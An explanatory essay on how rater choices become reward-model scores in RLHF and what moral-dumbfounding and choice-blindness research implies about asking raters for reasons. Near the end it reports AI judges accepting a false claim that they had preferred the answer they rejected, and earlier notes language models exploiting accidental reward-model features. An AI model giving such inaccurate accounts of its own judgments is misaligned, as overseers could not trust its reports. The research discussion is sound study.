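# Moral Intuitions in Preference Data: What Reward Models Learn from Judgments Raters Cannot Explain, and What Asking for Reasons Changes

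## How does a rater's choice become a reward, and what can a rater be asked to write?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A language model is first trained to predict text, so it continues a prompt with words that were likely in its training material, and those words can be rude, false or dangerous. Nobody has managed to write a formula for how good an answer is, so developers ask raters (also called annotators or labelers) to read two answers to the same prompt and choose one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score, and developers use the scores to tune the language model.

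Some of those choices are at least partly moral. A rater may pick an answer because it is clearer, but also because the other one seemed cruel or too willing to help with something shabby. The rater may not be able to say why. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people hold to a moral judgment while admitting that they have no reason for it. One question is whether moral judgments that no rater has put into words reach the reward model. Another is how the training signal changes when developers ask raters for a written reason or a decision under a written rule. A yes to the first question does not settle the second, because a reward model that learns unstated judgments well may also learn prejudices, and asking for reasons could filter those out or could remove sound judgments along with them.

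### From two answers to a tuned model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described an early version of the whole pipeline at the AI company Anthropic. Raters typed requests into a chat window. At each turn the model offered two replies, the rater picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In separate conversations, raters tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* reply. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Raters could also mark how strong a preference was, but the researchers dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and treated all the others as equal. Each record in the preference data therefore consisted of a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them.

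The next step is to fit a reward model to these records. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the usual construction: engineers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers and Δ for the difference r(A) − r(B). Then the probability that a rater prefers A is

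P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Training consists of adjusting the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. The quantity to minimize, the loss, is for each pair

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

with the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.3 and B at 1.3. The difference is 1.0, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. If the rater did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. The correction to the score difference is also larger after a surprise: its size is proportional to the probability that the model had given to the other outcome, so the unexpected choice of B moves the scores about 2.7 times as hard as the expected choice of A.

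Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would have given the same result. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The data also don't distinguish moral disagreement from shared hesitation. The formula yields a difference of 1.0 when about 73 raters in 100 pick A, whether 73 are certain and 27 disagree with them or all 100 are wavering.

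In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to look at these answers, so it matters how long the scores stay reliable. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their data in half, training a reward model on each half, and tuning a language model against one while tracking the scores from the other. The two reward models agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for tuning gave higher scores than the other. A language model trained this way will learn to produce whatever its reward model has learned to reward, including features it rewards only by accident. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and tune the language model directly on the same kind of rater choices.

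In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) question the foundations of this method. They trace it to control engineering, where success has a clear measure, such as the least energy used. Applying it to language assumes that any preference can be quantified, an idea they trace back to Bentham. *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the many things that a reward model combines into one number.

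### What a bare choice leaves out

Suppose a man writes that his father has died and asks for a light opening to the eulogy. One answer offers a joke about the father's drinking, and the other offers a fond story about his terrible driving. The rater picks the story. The rater may have found the joke disrespectful to the dead or just unfunny, or may have preferred the story because it was longer and looked like more work. The recorded choice and the training loss are the same in every case, so only patterns across a great many choices could separate the moral explanation from the others.

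Developers can try to get more out of the rater, or do without one. There are four main arrangements.

The simplest thing to ask a rater for is a choice with no explanation. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though they did tell them that lying isn't helpful. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of close checking, but the crowd was small. At one point, roughly twenty people had produced about 80% of the data.

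A developer can also ask raters to make a choice and then write a rationale, the reason for that choice. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA had three to five raters judge each pair of answers. Each rater first graded both answers separately for qualities such as correctness, then picked one of seven options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Neither response is valid", and wrote a justification. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by people.

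An ordinary reward model trained on this dataset with the Bradley–Terry loss learns from the raters' choices, and perhaps the strength of those choices, but not from their written reasons. Using the reasons requires a different design, such as a generative reward model, which writes out reasons before naming the better answer. Wang and colleagues also filtered the votes. They kept the three most similar votes on each pair, dropped the tenth of the tasks where even those were far apart, and excluded the 22% of samples whose votes averaged about zero. This raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The filtering is a sensible way to remove careless votes, but it also removes moral dissent.

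In the third arrangement, raters choose under stated principles, which are general rules or values meant to apply to many cases. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares how early projects did this. OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions for their raters in 2022, settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. DeepMind's researchers asked about one rule at a time, such as whether a reply contained threats or gave financial advice. Coyne argues that many instructions are too vague to guide raters' choices. A rater told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot know whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal conviction, so the resulting data will mix all three. In practice, the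 fewer cases the principles settle, the more raters choose by intuition.

The fourth arrangement, introduced by *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, keeps the written principles but replaces the rater with an AI judge. The judge applies the principles to pairs of answers, and its rankings replace human labels for harm. In *Constitutional AI*, people still judged helpfulness. Unstated judgment also remains in the process, because the principles have to be applied to particular cases. Coyne observes that when a model decides whether a word like "harmful" applies, it draws on intuitions in the human text from which it learned the word. Those intuitions come from the people who wrote that text, who, unlike raters, were not recruited or instructed.

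### A rationale is not a principle

A rater's rationale explains one choice. For the eulogy, it might read: "The drinking joke would humiliate the family." A principle, such as "Avoid humor at the expense of the dead", would apply to thousands of prompts. The rationale does not determine the principle, because it fits a rule about the dead, about addiction, or about embarrassing relatives in public equally well. These rules would lead to different judgments of a roast at a retirement party, so somebody has to decide which features of the eulogy mattered.

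Rationales also differ from principles in timing. A rater writes a rationale after choosing, so it may be a post hoc justification, a reason composed afterward that did not produce the judgment. A principle comes before the choice and can change it.

Developers' documents sometimes combine the two forms. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, contains both general rules and short examples with a good and a bad answer. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, and the bad one dwells on the need to justify such a business ethically. The example is very nearly a preference record with a rationale attached, and is included to show how far a principle applies.

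### What developers use now

The public evidence for 2025 and 2026 is patchy. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the technical document for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had trained the model with both human and AI feedback, and that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection" among other tasks. It used the same phrase later that year for Claude Opus 5, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for that model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also uses an AI judge. A constitution is a document of principles that developers use to train or judge a model, and according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Claude itself uses the document to produce training data that includes rankings of possible responses.

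Anthropic uses both human choices and principles applied by a model. The term "preference selection" doesn't make clear what its raters see or write, since it could mean a click alone or a click followed by a paragraph of reasons.

OpenAI's statements are less specific. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, and adds that no single method teaches everything in it. For its model GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. This establishes that written principles guide the training and that people contribute to it, but not that anyone consults the Model Spec while comparing two answers. For rationales, the firm evidence comes from NVIDIA's release. Lambert considers the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole method, and writes that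 the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

### An early argument for asking people

In 2022, Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage on tasks that call on intricate intuitions, which are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". This was a reason for choosing conversation as the task, not an experimental finding, but Coyne still repeats it in 2026 as the usual argument for using human feedback.

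The claim about automation is now dated, because the same group automated the labels for harm eight months later. Machines now routinely produce rankings, but it is still unclear whether those rankings contain the intuitions people would have brought. "Difficult to formalize" has held up better, at least in the opinion of developers. OpenAI does not expect everything that matters about a model's behavior to be reducible to explicit rules, and Anthropic has replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a document that explains the reasons behind them. But these are views about how to write rules, not evidence that a rater's click supplies what the rules omit.

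Choices are easy to elicit, but it is much harder to get choices that researchers share. When Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with their raters' on about 320 pairs, the two groups agreed around 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement must come from answers of nearly equal quality and from facts that raters did not check (they often preferred replies containing dead links). The argument also assumes that people have moral intuitions they can report on request but cannot explain, which psychologists were testing well before anyone trained a reward model.

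## Do people make moral judgments they cannot justify?

The term "moral dumbfounding" comes from an interview study at the University of Virginia. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) asked about thirty students to judge a series of odd situations, and an interviewer then argued with their answers.

The most famous story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister traveling through France. Alone in a cabin one night, they decide to have sex, mostly out of curiosity. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide never to repeat it, tell nobody, and feel closer afterward. In another story, a woman at a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody is harmed, because Western students usually cite harm when they condemn something.

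The lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding*, which quote the original report at length, also describe three comparison tasks. Two had little to do with morality. Students could drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilized cockroach in it, and they could sell their soul for two dollars by signing a slip of paper marked as not binding. The third was the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. The researchers expected students to reason about this one because there are real interests on both sides.

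For each task, the interviewer asked for a verdict and reasons, then argued against the reasons. The interviewer answered concerns about inbreeding by pointing to the two forms of contraception, and concerns about emotional damage by pointing out that the story rules it out. Afterward, the students filled in a questionnaire about how confused, irritated and confident they had felt, and whether they had relied on reasoning or gut feeling.

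Few participants changed their minds. The share who said that what Julie and Mark did in the incest story was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. Others said the act was just wrong, or admitted that they couldn't explain their judgment. Both responses were least common for the Heinz story and significantly more common for the incest story. Participants also admitted more often that they couldn't explain themselves when judging the stories about cannibalism and selling one's soul.

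This is thin evidence for such an influential claim. In the doctoral thesis *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) points out that the study had a final sample of 30, never went through peer review, and did not report how many students the researchers classed as dumbfounded. The proportion who had not changed their minds by the end, 68%, does not measure dumbfounding, because it includes anyone who simply thought the interviewer's arguments were bad.

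### Judgment first, reasons afterward

In 2001 Haidt used these interviews to introduce a general theory, the social intuitionist model. On this theory, a person who hears about Julie and Mark has a moral intuition, which is a quick verdict that comes with a feeling of good or bad and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. People mostly start reasoning when somebody asks them why, and they look for support for the verdict they have already reached. Haidt compared the intuition to a dog and the reasoning to its tail. The model is "social" because giving reasons mainly affects other people, and may shift their intuitions. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a new judgment in private, but thought this was rare.

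Rationalism, the opposing view, holds that moral judgments come from reasons or principles. It had long dominated the field through the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who measured children's moral development by the quality of their justifications. Dumbfounding seems to count against rationalism, since a person who judged on the basis of reasons ought to drop the judgment when they have no reasons left. If Haidt is right, a rater's rationale is usually a post hoc justification and a poor guide to what produced the choice.

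The inference is not conclusive, though, because people may judge for a reason they can't put into words, or may have a reason and choose not to share it.

### Did the students believe the story?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had good reasons, which the interviewer had rejected. They first asked 24 undergraduates how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The undergraduates rated the idea that the siblings would keep their secret at 83, the idea that sex would not damage their relationship at about 25, and the idea that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them at 20.

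The researchers reran the interview with 28 students. Twenty-one disapproved, and none changed their minds. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of reasons that students picked from a list fell from two to about 0.3. Fifteen at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the usual signs, these students were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 later said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the experimenters pointed out the mismatch to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

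In a final study, Royzman and colleagues spread their questions to each of 53 students over several weeks so that earlier answers would not shape later ones. They counted a student as dumbfounded only if he or she condemned the siblings while believing both that no harm would follow and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when somebody gets hurt. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and four of them condemned the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four withdrew the judgment, one withdrew the principle, and one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks. The remaining man was the only one of the 53 students who still counted as dumbfounded.

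The rerun interview is the strongest part of this work because it shows that an interviewer can stop people from saying things they still believe. That should worry anyone who collects written rationales. It is less clear that the students' beliefs about harm produced their verdicts, since somebody who finds the act repellent may infer that it must end badly. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, and answer that such a person still has a reason. That is a fair reply to the claim that people have no reasons at all, but it concedes much of Haidt's theory, which is that the reasons come after the judgment.

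Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, propose that readers can believe the whole story and still condemn Julie and Mark for the risk they took, since the two could not know beforehand that their night would turn out well. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, because he might have killed somebody.

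To test this, Stanley and colleagues showed 238 people online a milder version of the story, in which the couple were first cousins, along with a cannibalism story. The more likely harm seemed to people, the more wrong they judged the act, with a correlation of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibalism. In a later experiment, drawing attention to harms that might have happened made judgments harsher, so perceived risk seems to have some causal influence. But in another of their experiments, with 205 people, judgments of the cousins correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). Stanley and colleagues suggest that risk may explain earlier findings about disgust, but the correlations are also consistent with people feeling disgust first and seeing danger afterward.

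### How often people run out of reasons

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, defined a fixed measure of the phenomenon. They repeated the original interviews and then moved the procedure to a computer. After reading counterarguments, participants chose between saying that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounded. In the revised computer task, the rate was 20% among students and 16% in an online sample, or 32% and 24% if bare declarations such as "it's just wrong" also counted.

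Researchers disagree about whether these answers should count as failures to give a reason. Royzman and colleagues argue that a student who writes "incest" as the reason is stating a rule in shorthand. In their data, students who answered this way were more likely to hold that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. McHugh replies that "because it's wrong" doesn't explain why it is wrong. McHugh's group has since used the stricter count so that its results don't depend on who is right.

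In 2020 the same group criticized Royzman's way of deciding who has a reason. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues) argues that people will endorse reasons that had nothing to do with their decision. Suppose two friends are thinking about a swim, and one declines because changing and drying off is too much effort. The other adds that the place will be crowded anyway because of a surfing competition, and the first replies, "Yeah exactly!" He has endorsed the crowds as a reason, though he had decided not to swim before his friend mentioned them.

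The researchers therefore attributed a judgment to a reason only if the person had stated it in their own words before being prompted and also endorsed it when asked. In two of the studies, they also tested for consistency, on the grounds that anyone who condemned Julie and Mark for risking harm should also object to other risky activities, including boxing and contact sports. For each study, the table shows how many of the people remaining after each exclusion rule chose "wrong, but I can't think of a reason".

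| Participants | Nobody excluded | Excluding all who endorsed a reason (Royzman's rule) | Excluding only those who stated and endorsed it | Also requiring consistent use of the harm reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | not tested |
| 111 | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
| 502 | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

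Royzman's rule clearly gives wrong results. In the first of these studies, 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did had endorsed a belief that was supposed to explain why they would condemn it. But the boxing test is too strict. Only one person in 111 passed it, and someone can reasonably worry about harm to a family and still enjoy rugby. McHugh and colleagues concede that people may hold narrower principles about harm than the one they tested. The fourth column is probably the best guide, and it shows dumbfounding in 15% to 18% of the people who remained.

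The table also suggests that Royzman's near-zero result was partly due to a small sample, because under the same rule 9 out of 84 people in the largest study were dumbfounded. The follow-up interviews also reduced Royzman's count, which fell from four in 53 to one after the researchers confronted people with their own inconsistencies. McHugh and colleagues note that this is the kind of social pressure that Royzman's team had blamed for dumbfounding.

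In notes for a university course, also titled *Moral Dumbfounding*, the lecturer raises a different objection. Haidt's team predicted more dumbfounding for the harmless taboo stories than for Heinz, but Royzman and colleagues left Heinz out, so their estimate for one story, however careful, doesn't test that prediction.

Until recently, all of this evidence came from Western samples. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, ran the computer task in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa, using the incest and cannibalism stories, Heinz, and the footbridge dilemma, in which a man pushes a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Dumbfounding appeared in all three samples, but the cannibalism story produced the most among the Chinese participants, while the footbridge dilemma produced the most in the other two. This weakens the idea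 that dumbfounding is mainly a matter of sexual disgust. The researchers suggest that people learn to class certain acts as wrong through repetition, often without ever discussing why, so the verdict becomes automatic and comes without a reason.

Some evidence suggests that dumbfounding also depends on how much attention people can spare. Haidt and Björklund reported that a distracting task made dumbfounding more common without changing people's judgments, but they left that experiment out of the 2000 draft. McHugh's thesis found only weak support for this kind of explanation. A later preregistered study, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, found stronger support.

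So some people do run out of reasons, though far fewer than the early accounts implied.

### Rules that people follow but do not state

The students who condemned Julie and Mark could all have stated a rule that fitted their verdict, that siblings shouldn't have sex, but some of them lacked a further reason for the rule. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) made this criticism of Haidt's method in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* and asked instead whether people can state the rule that their own judgments follow.

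To answer this question, the researchers first had to establish what the rules were. Visitors to a website rated 32 short scenarios, nearly all about killing some people to save others, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The test scenarios formed 18 pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differed in only one respect. In one scenario, a boxcar is rolling toward five people, and Evan can pull a lever that drops a man from a footbridge into its path, which will kill the man and slow the boxcar. The researchers compared Evan's case with those of three other characters.

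Evan saves five people by pulling a lever that drops a man in front of a boxcar. Jeff could prevent the man from falling but lets him drop. If people judge Evan more harshly than Jeff, they are treating harm by action as worse than harm by omission, which the researchers call the action principle. Frank pushes the man with his own hands, and judging him more harshly than Evan reflects the contact principle. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man there, who dies. Evan's plan needs the victim because his body slows the boxcar, whereas Dennis would have saved the five even if the side track had been empty. Judging Evan more harshly than Dennis follows the intention principle, which holds that harm as a means is worse than the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect.

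The average ratings of 332 people differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The researchers then showed people pairs on which their ratings had followed a principle, and asked them to explain why they had rated the two cases differently. The standard for an adequate justification was lenient: people could cite any factual difference between the cases that could account for their ratings.

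| Responses among 526 justifications | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate justification | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Unsure how to justify the ratings, or unable to | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Claimed a mistake, or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

Most people could state the action principle, but fewer than a third adequately explained the judgments that followed the intention principle. People could often state the contact principle, but many then refused to endorse it. One participant wrote that they had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

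People who blamed a slip of the mouse probably made up at least some of these explanations when they could find no better one. If the slips had been real, the judgments would have been errors, and such errors should have been equally common for all three principles. Cushman and colleagues found that people gave these explanations after 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged, but after only 5% of the action pairs. Several scenarios appeared in more than one kind of pair, so the wording of the stories can't easily explain the difference.

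The high figure for action calls for more caution because it shows only that people can state the action principle when asked, not that they reasoned from it when they made their judgments. They may have worked it out on the spot by comparing the two cases. The researchers say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) found the same split in a larger sample of about 5,000 web visitors. About 89% said it was acceptable for a passenger to turn a runaway train away from five people and onto one, but only 11% said it was acceptable for a bystander to shove a man in front of the train to save the five. The difference held in all 36 demographic groups large enough to test, defined by traits such as nationality, religion, education and age, though English speakers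 were heavily overrepresented. When the researchers asked people who had judged the two cases differently to explain why, 70% of the usable explanations failed to account for the difference. Even among those who had read some moral philosophy, only 41% gave an adequate explanation.

Those two cases differ in several ways, so the team also tested a pair that isolates intention. When the man's death was a side effect, 72% allowed the act, compared with 56% when his death was the means of stopping the train. These figures come from separate groups, each judging one of the two cases first. When the same people judged both cases in one sitting, only 5.8% gave different answers, presumably because the cases looked so alike that different answers seemed inconsistent. A moral distinction can therefore be clear across a population even when hardly any individual shows it in a single session.

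### Regular judgments and erratic ones

This second line of research matters more for reward models than the argument over Julie and Mark. A reward model can learn a moral distinction only if raters' choices vary systematically with it, whether or not the raters can defend those choices.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers to questions about hard decisions. In each pair, one answer recommends a plan that harms someone as a means to its goal, and the other recommends an equally useful plan that causes the same harm as a side effect. If raters choose the side-effect answer 65% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model fits a score difference of log(65/35), or about 0.62, in its favor. If none of the raters could say what they were responding to, their judgment would be regular but unstated.

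Now suppose that raters feel just as strongly about each pair, but their choices depend on mood, tiredness or what they read that morning. They will split about evenly, and the fitted difference will be close to zero. The reward model learns nothing from these erratic judgments, even if they feel like deep intuitions to the raters. They also weaken any regular pattern in the data. If half of the choices in the first example became coin flips, the share would fall from 65% to 57.5% and the score difference from 0.62 to about 0.30.

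Dumbfounding is separate from inconsistency. About 80% of the Virginia students initially declined to call the incest OK, so their verdicts were fairly regular, and a statistical learner could have picked up the pattern whether the students were dumbfounded, privately worried about harm, or following a rule against incest. Conversely, a rater may write a fluent reason for every choice and still choose differently the next week. People will even give reasons for options they did not choose, an effect called choice blindness.

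However, the regularity in these experiments is modest. In the boxcar pair that tests intention, the average ratings differed by half a point on the seven-point scale, while the gap for individual participants had a standard deviation of nearly 1.7 points, so many people must have seen no difference or the opposite one. A pattern like this would emerge only from many choices by many raters, and only if the data included enough cases that differed in the relevant way. The experiments used life-and-death dilemmas, and ordinary chatbot conversations don't come in matched pairs, so the results make unstated regularities in preference data plausible but don't demonstrate any.

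Judgments can follow a regular pattern without being sound. Judgments about contact were about as regular as judgments about intention, and a reward model could learn either pattern. Asking for reasons would affect the two differently, because many people can name the contact principle and some then reject it, while most cannot name the intention principle. This assumes that people would judge the same way if they knew they had to explain themselves.

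## Does asking people for reasons change their judgments?

A rater asked to write down a reason may misdescribe what led to the choice, or may choose differently because of the request. An inaccurate reason alone doesn't affect a developer who trains only on choices, but a changed choice stays in the training data even if the developer discards the reasons.

### Reasons that misdescribe a choice

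The best-known demonstration that people misreport the reasons for their judgments comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In a pretend consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They had tried to influence the choice through the smell of the garments, which didn't work, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked about it directly.

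In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean-moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the prompted answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide is the best-known brand, or that their mother uses it.

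Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice usually work out what would plausibly lead someone to choose that way, rather than remembering how they made it. Part of the evidence comes from experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people are less likely to help somebody in distress when other bystanders are present. Participants insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. If the participants had special access to their own reasons, they should have judged the bystanders' influence more accurately than people who weren't there.

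According to the theory, people's reports can be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and is something people expect to matter. For example, a rater who rejects an answer because it recommends mixing bleach and ammonia will probably say so, but one put off by a slightly chilly tone may instead praise the other answer's clear structure.

These studies don't measure how often people's reasons are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to misreport. They admit that their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson acknowledged in 2002 that the paper had gone too far. The evidence also comes from comparing groups. Some students would have said "Tide" without the word pair, and for them the mother's detergent may have been the true reason.

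### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

Psychologists at Lund University found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face. Each person judged 15 pairs. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice. For three of those pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the one they had not chosen.

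Excluding two people who saw through the trick left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 13% of them at the time, and no more than 26% counting suspicions that came out in an interview afterward. The swaps were no easier to notice when the two faces looked less alike. Among the people who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would spot such a swap if anyone tried it.

Judges compared the reasons people gave after a swap with the reasons they gave for their real choices, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty. Some explanations after a swap fitted only the wrong face. For example, someone who had picked a blonde said they chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, so a participant might praise a woman's smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

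A confident and specific reason therefore need not come from the choice it explains. It would be a much bigger step to conclude that ordinary reasons are just as unconnected to people's choices, a possibility that Johansson and colleagues raise as a "radical reading" of their results. People who receive the photograph they chose may remember what they liked about it, but nobody can tell their explanations from those given for a swapped photograph just by reading them.

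The effect extends beyond faces. Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, swapped jams and teas in the same way, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. People are somewhat better at noticing changes to their moral opinions, but they still miss some.

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles. The others rated current controversies, such as whether large-scale government surveillance of email to fight crime and terrorism should be forbidden. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss three of their answers, a glued strip of paper had come off, revealing new wording for two of the statements. "Forbidden" now read "permitted", but the participant's rating had not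 changed.

People immediately noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed controversies, but 69% of them let at least one reversal pass, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original position at least once. The undetected reversals shifted people's stated positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when someone had circled 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, the reversal went unnoticed 31% of the time.

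Misreading probably explains part of this. The statements were long, a single word could reverse them, and people who noticed the change usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Participants' own ratings were also good evidence of what they thought, and most of us would trust our own handwriting over a vague sense that something is wrong.

Hall and colleagues point out that the result is also a problem for Haidt. It supports the claim that people compose reasons after the fact, but if a gut feeling produced each original rating, the reversed statement should have felt wrong. Some of these opinions may have been constructed preferences, which people form while answering a question, based on whatever is salient at the time. If so, people had no settled judgment to misreport when they gave their reasons.

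### Fifty raters and 200 swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the swap on the kind of task that produces preference data. Fifty crowd workers each judged 20 pairs of AI answers from Bai and colleagues' dataset. After some choices, raters saw one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per rater, the answer shown was the one the rater had rejected.

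Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. AI classifiers then sorted the justifications by which answer they described, and a manual check followed.

| What the rater wrote after a swap | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objection: this is the wrong answer | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall: describes the answer the rater really chose | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
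| Accepted: describes the swapped-in answer | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Generic: could describe either answer | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The "accepted" justifications are the clearest cases of invented reasons. For example, one rater chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The answer swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

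But the "recall" justifications are more common, and they support the opposite conclusion. These raters described what they had liked about their real choice, perhaps because they remembered it and typed their reason without reading the page closely. Such a rationale would be fine if it were stored with the original choice. The generic justifications would be nearly useless whether or not the choice had been swapped.

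A rater's silence also does not prove that they missed the swap. In a questionnaire at the end, nine raters who had never objected described the manipulation. Some may have worked it out only in hindsight, while others may have noticed a glitch and decided it wasn't worth reporting. The design also made swaps hard to spot because the page showed a single answer with no label, whereas professional rating platforms often keep both answers on the screen.

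Wu's study shows that raters' stated reasons can fail to match their choices, but it does not show that 91% of labels are wrong. The experiment swapped labels after raters had chosen, so the original clicks still recorded what they preferred at the time. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether raters fail to notice a swap or merely fail to object, since either way they leave a corrupted label in the data. That would be right if labels were swapped in ordinary data collection, but they are not. To measure how stable the choices are, researchers would have to ask the same raters about the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

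### AI judges and reversed labels

If people's explanations are this weakly related to their choices, a developer might prefer AI judges. Wu tested fifteen models, all older than today's leading ones, with a verbal version of the trick. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The experimenter then wrote something like "Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had picked B, and asked it to elaborate.

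Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu had the models first give a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models rejected nearly every false statement either way. Some models seem to rely on their earlier explanation, which is still in their context. This makes their judgments more consistent, but it is not evidence that the written reasons produced the choice.

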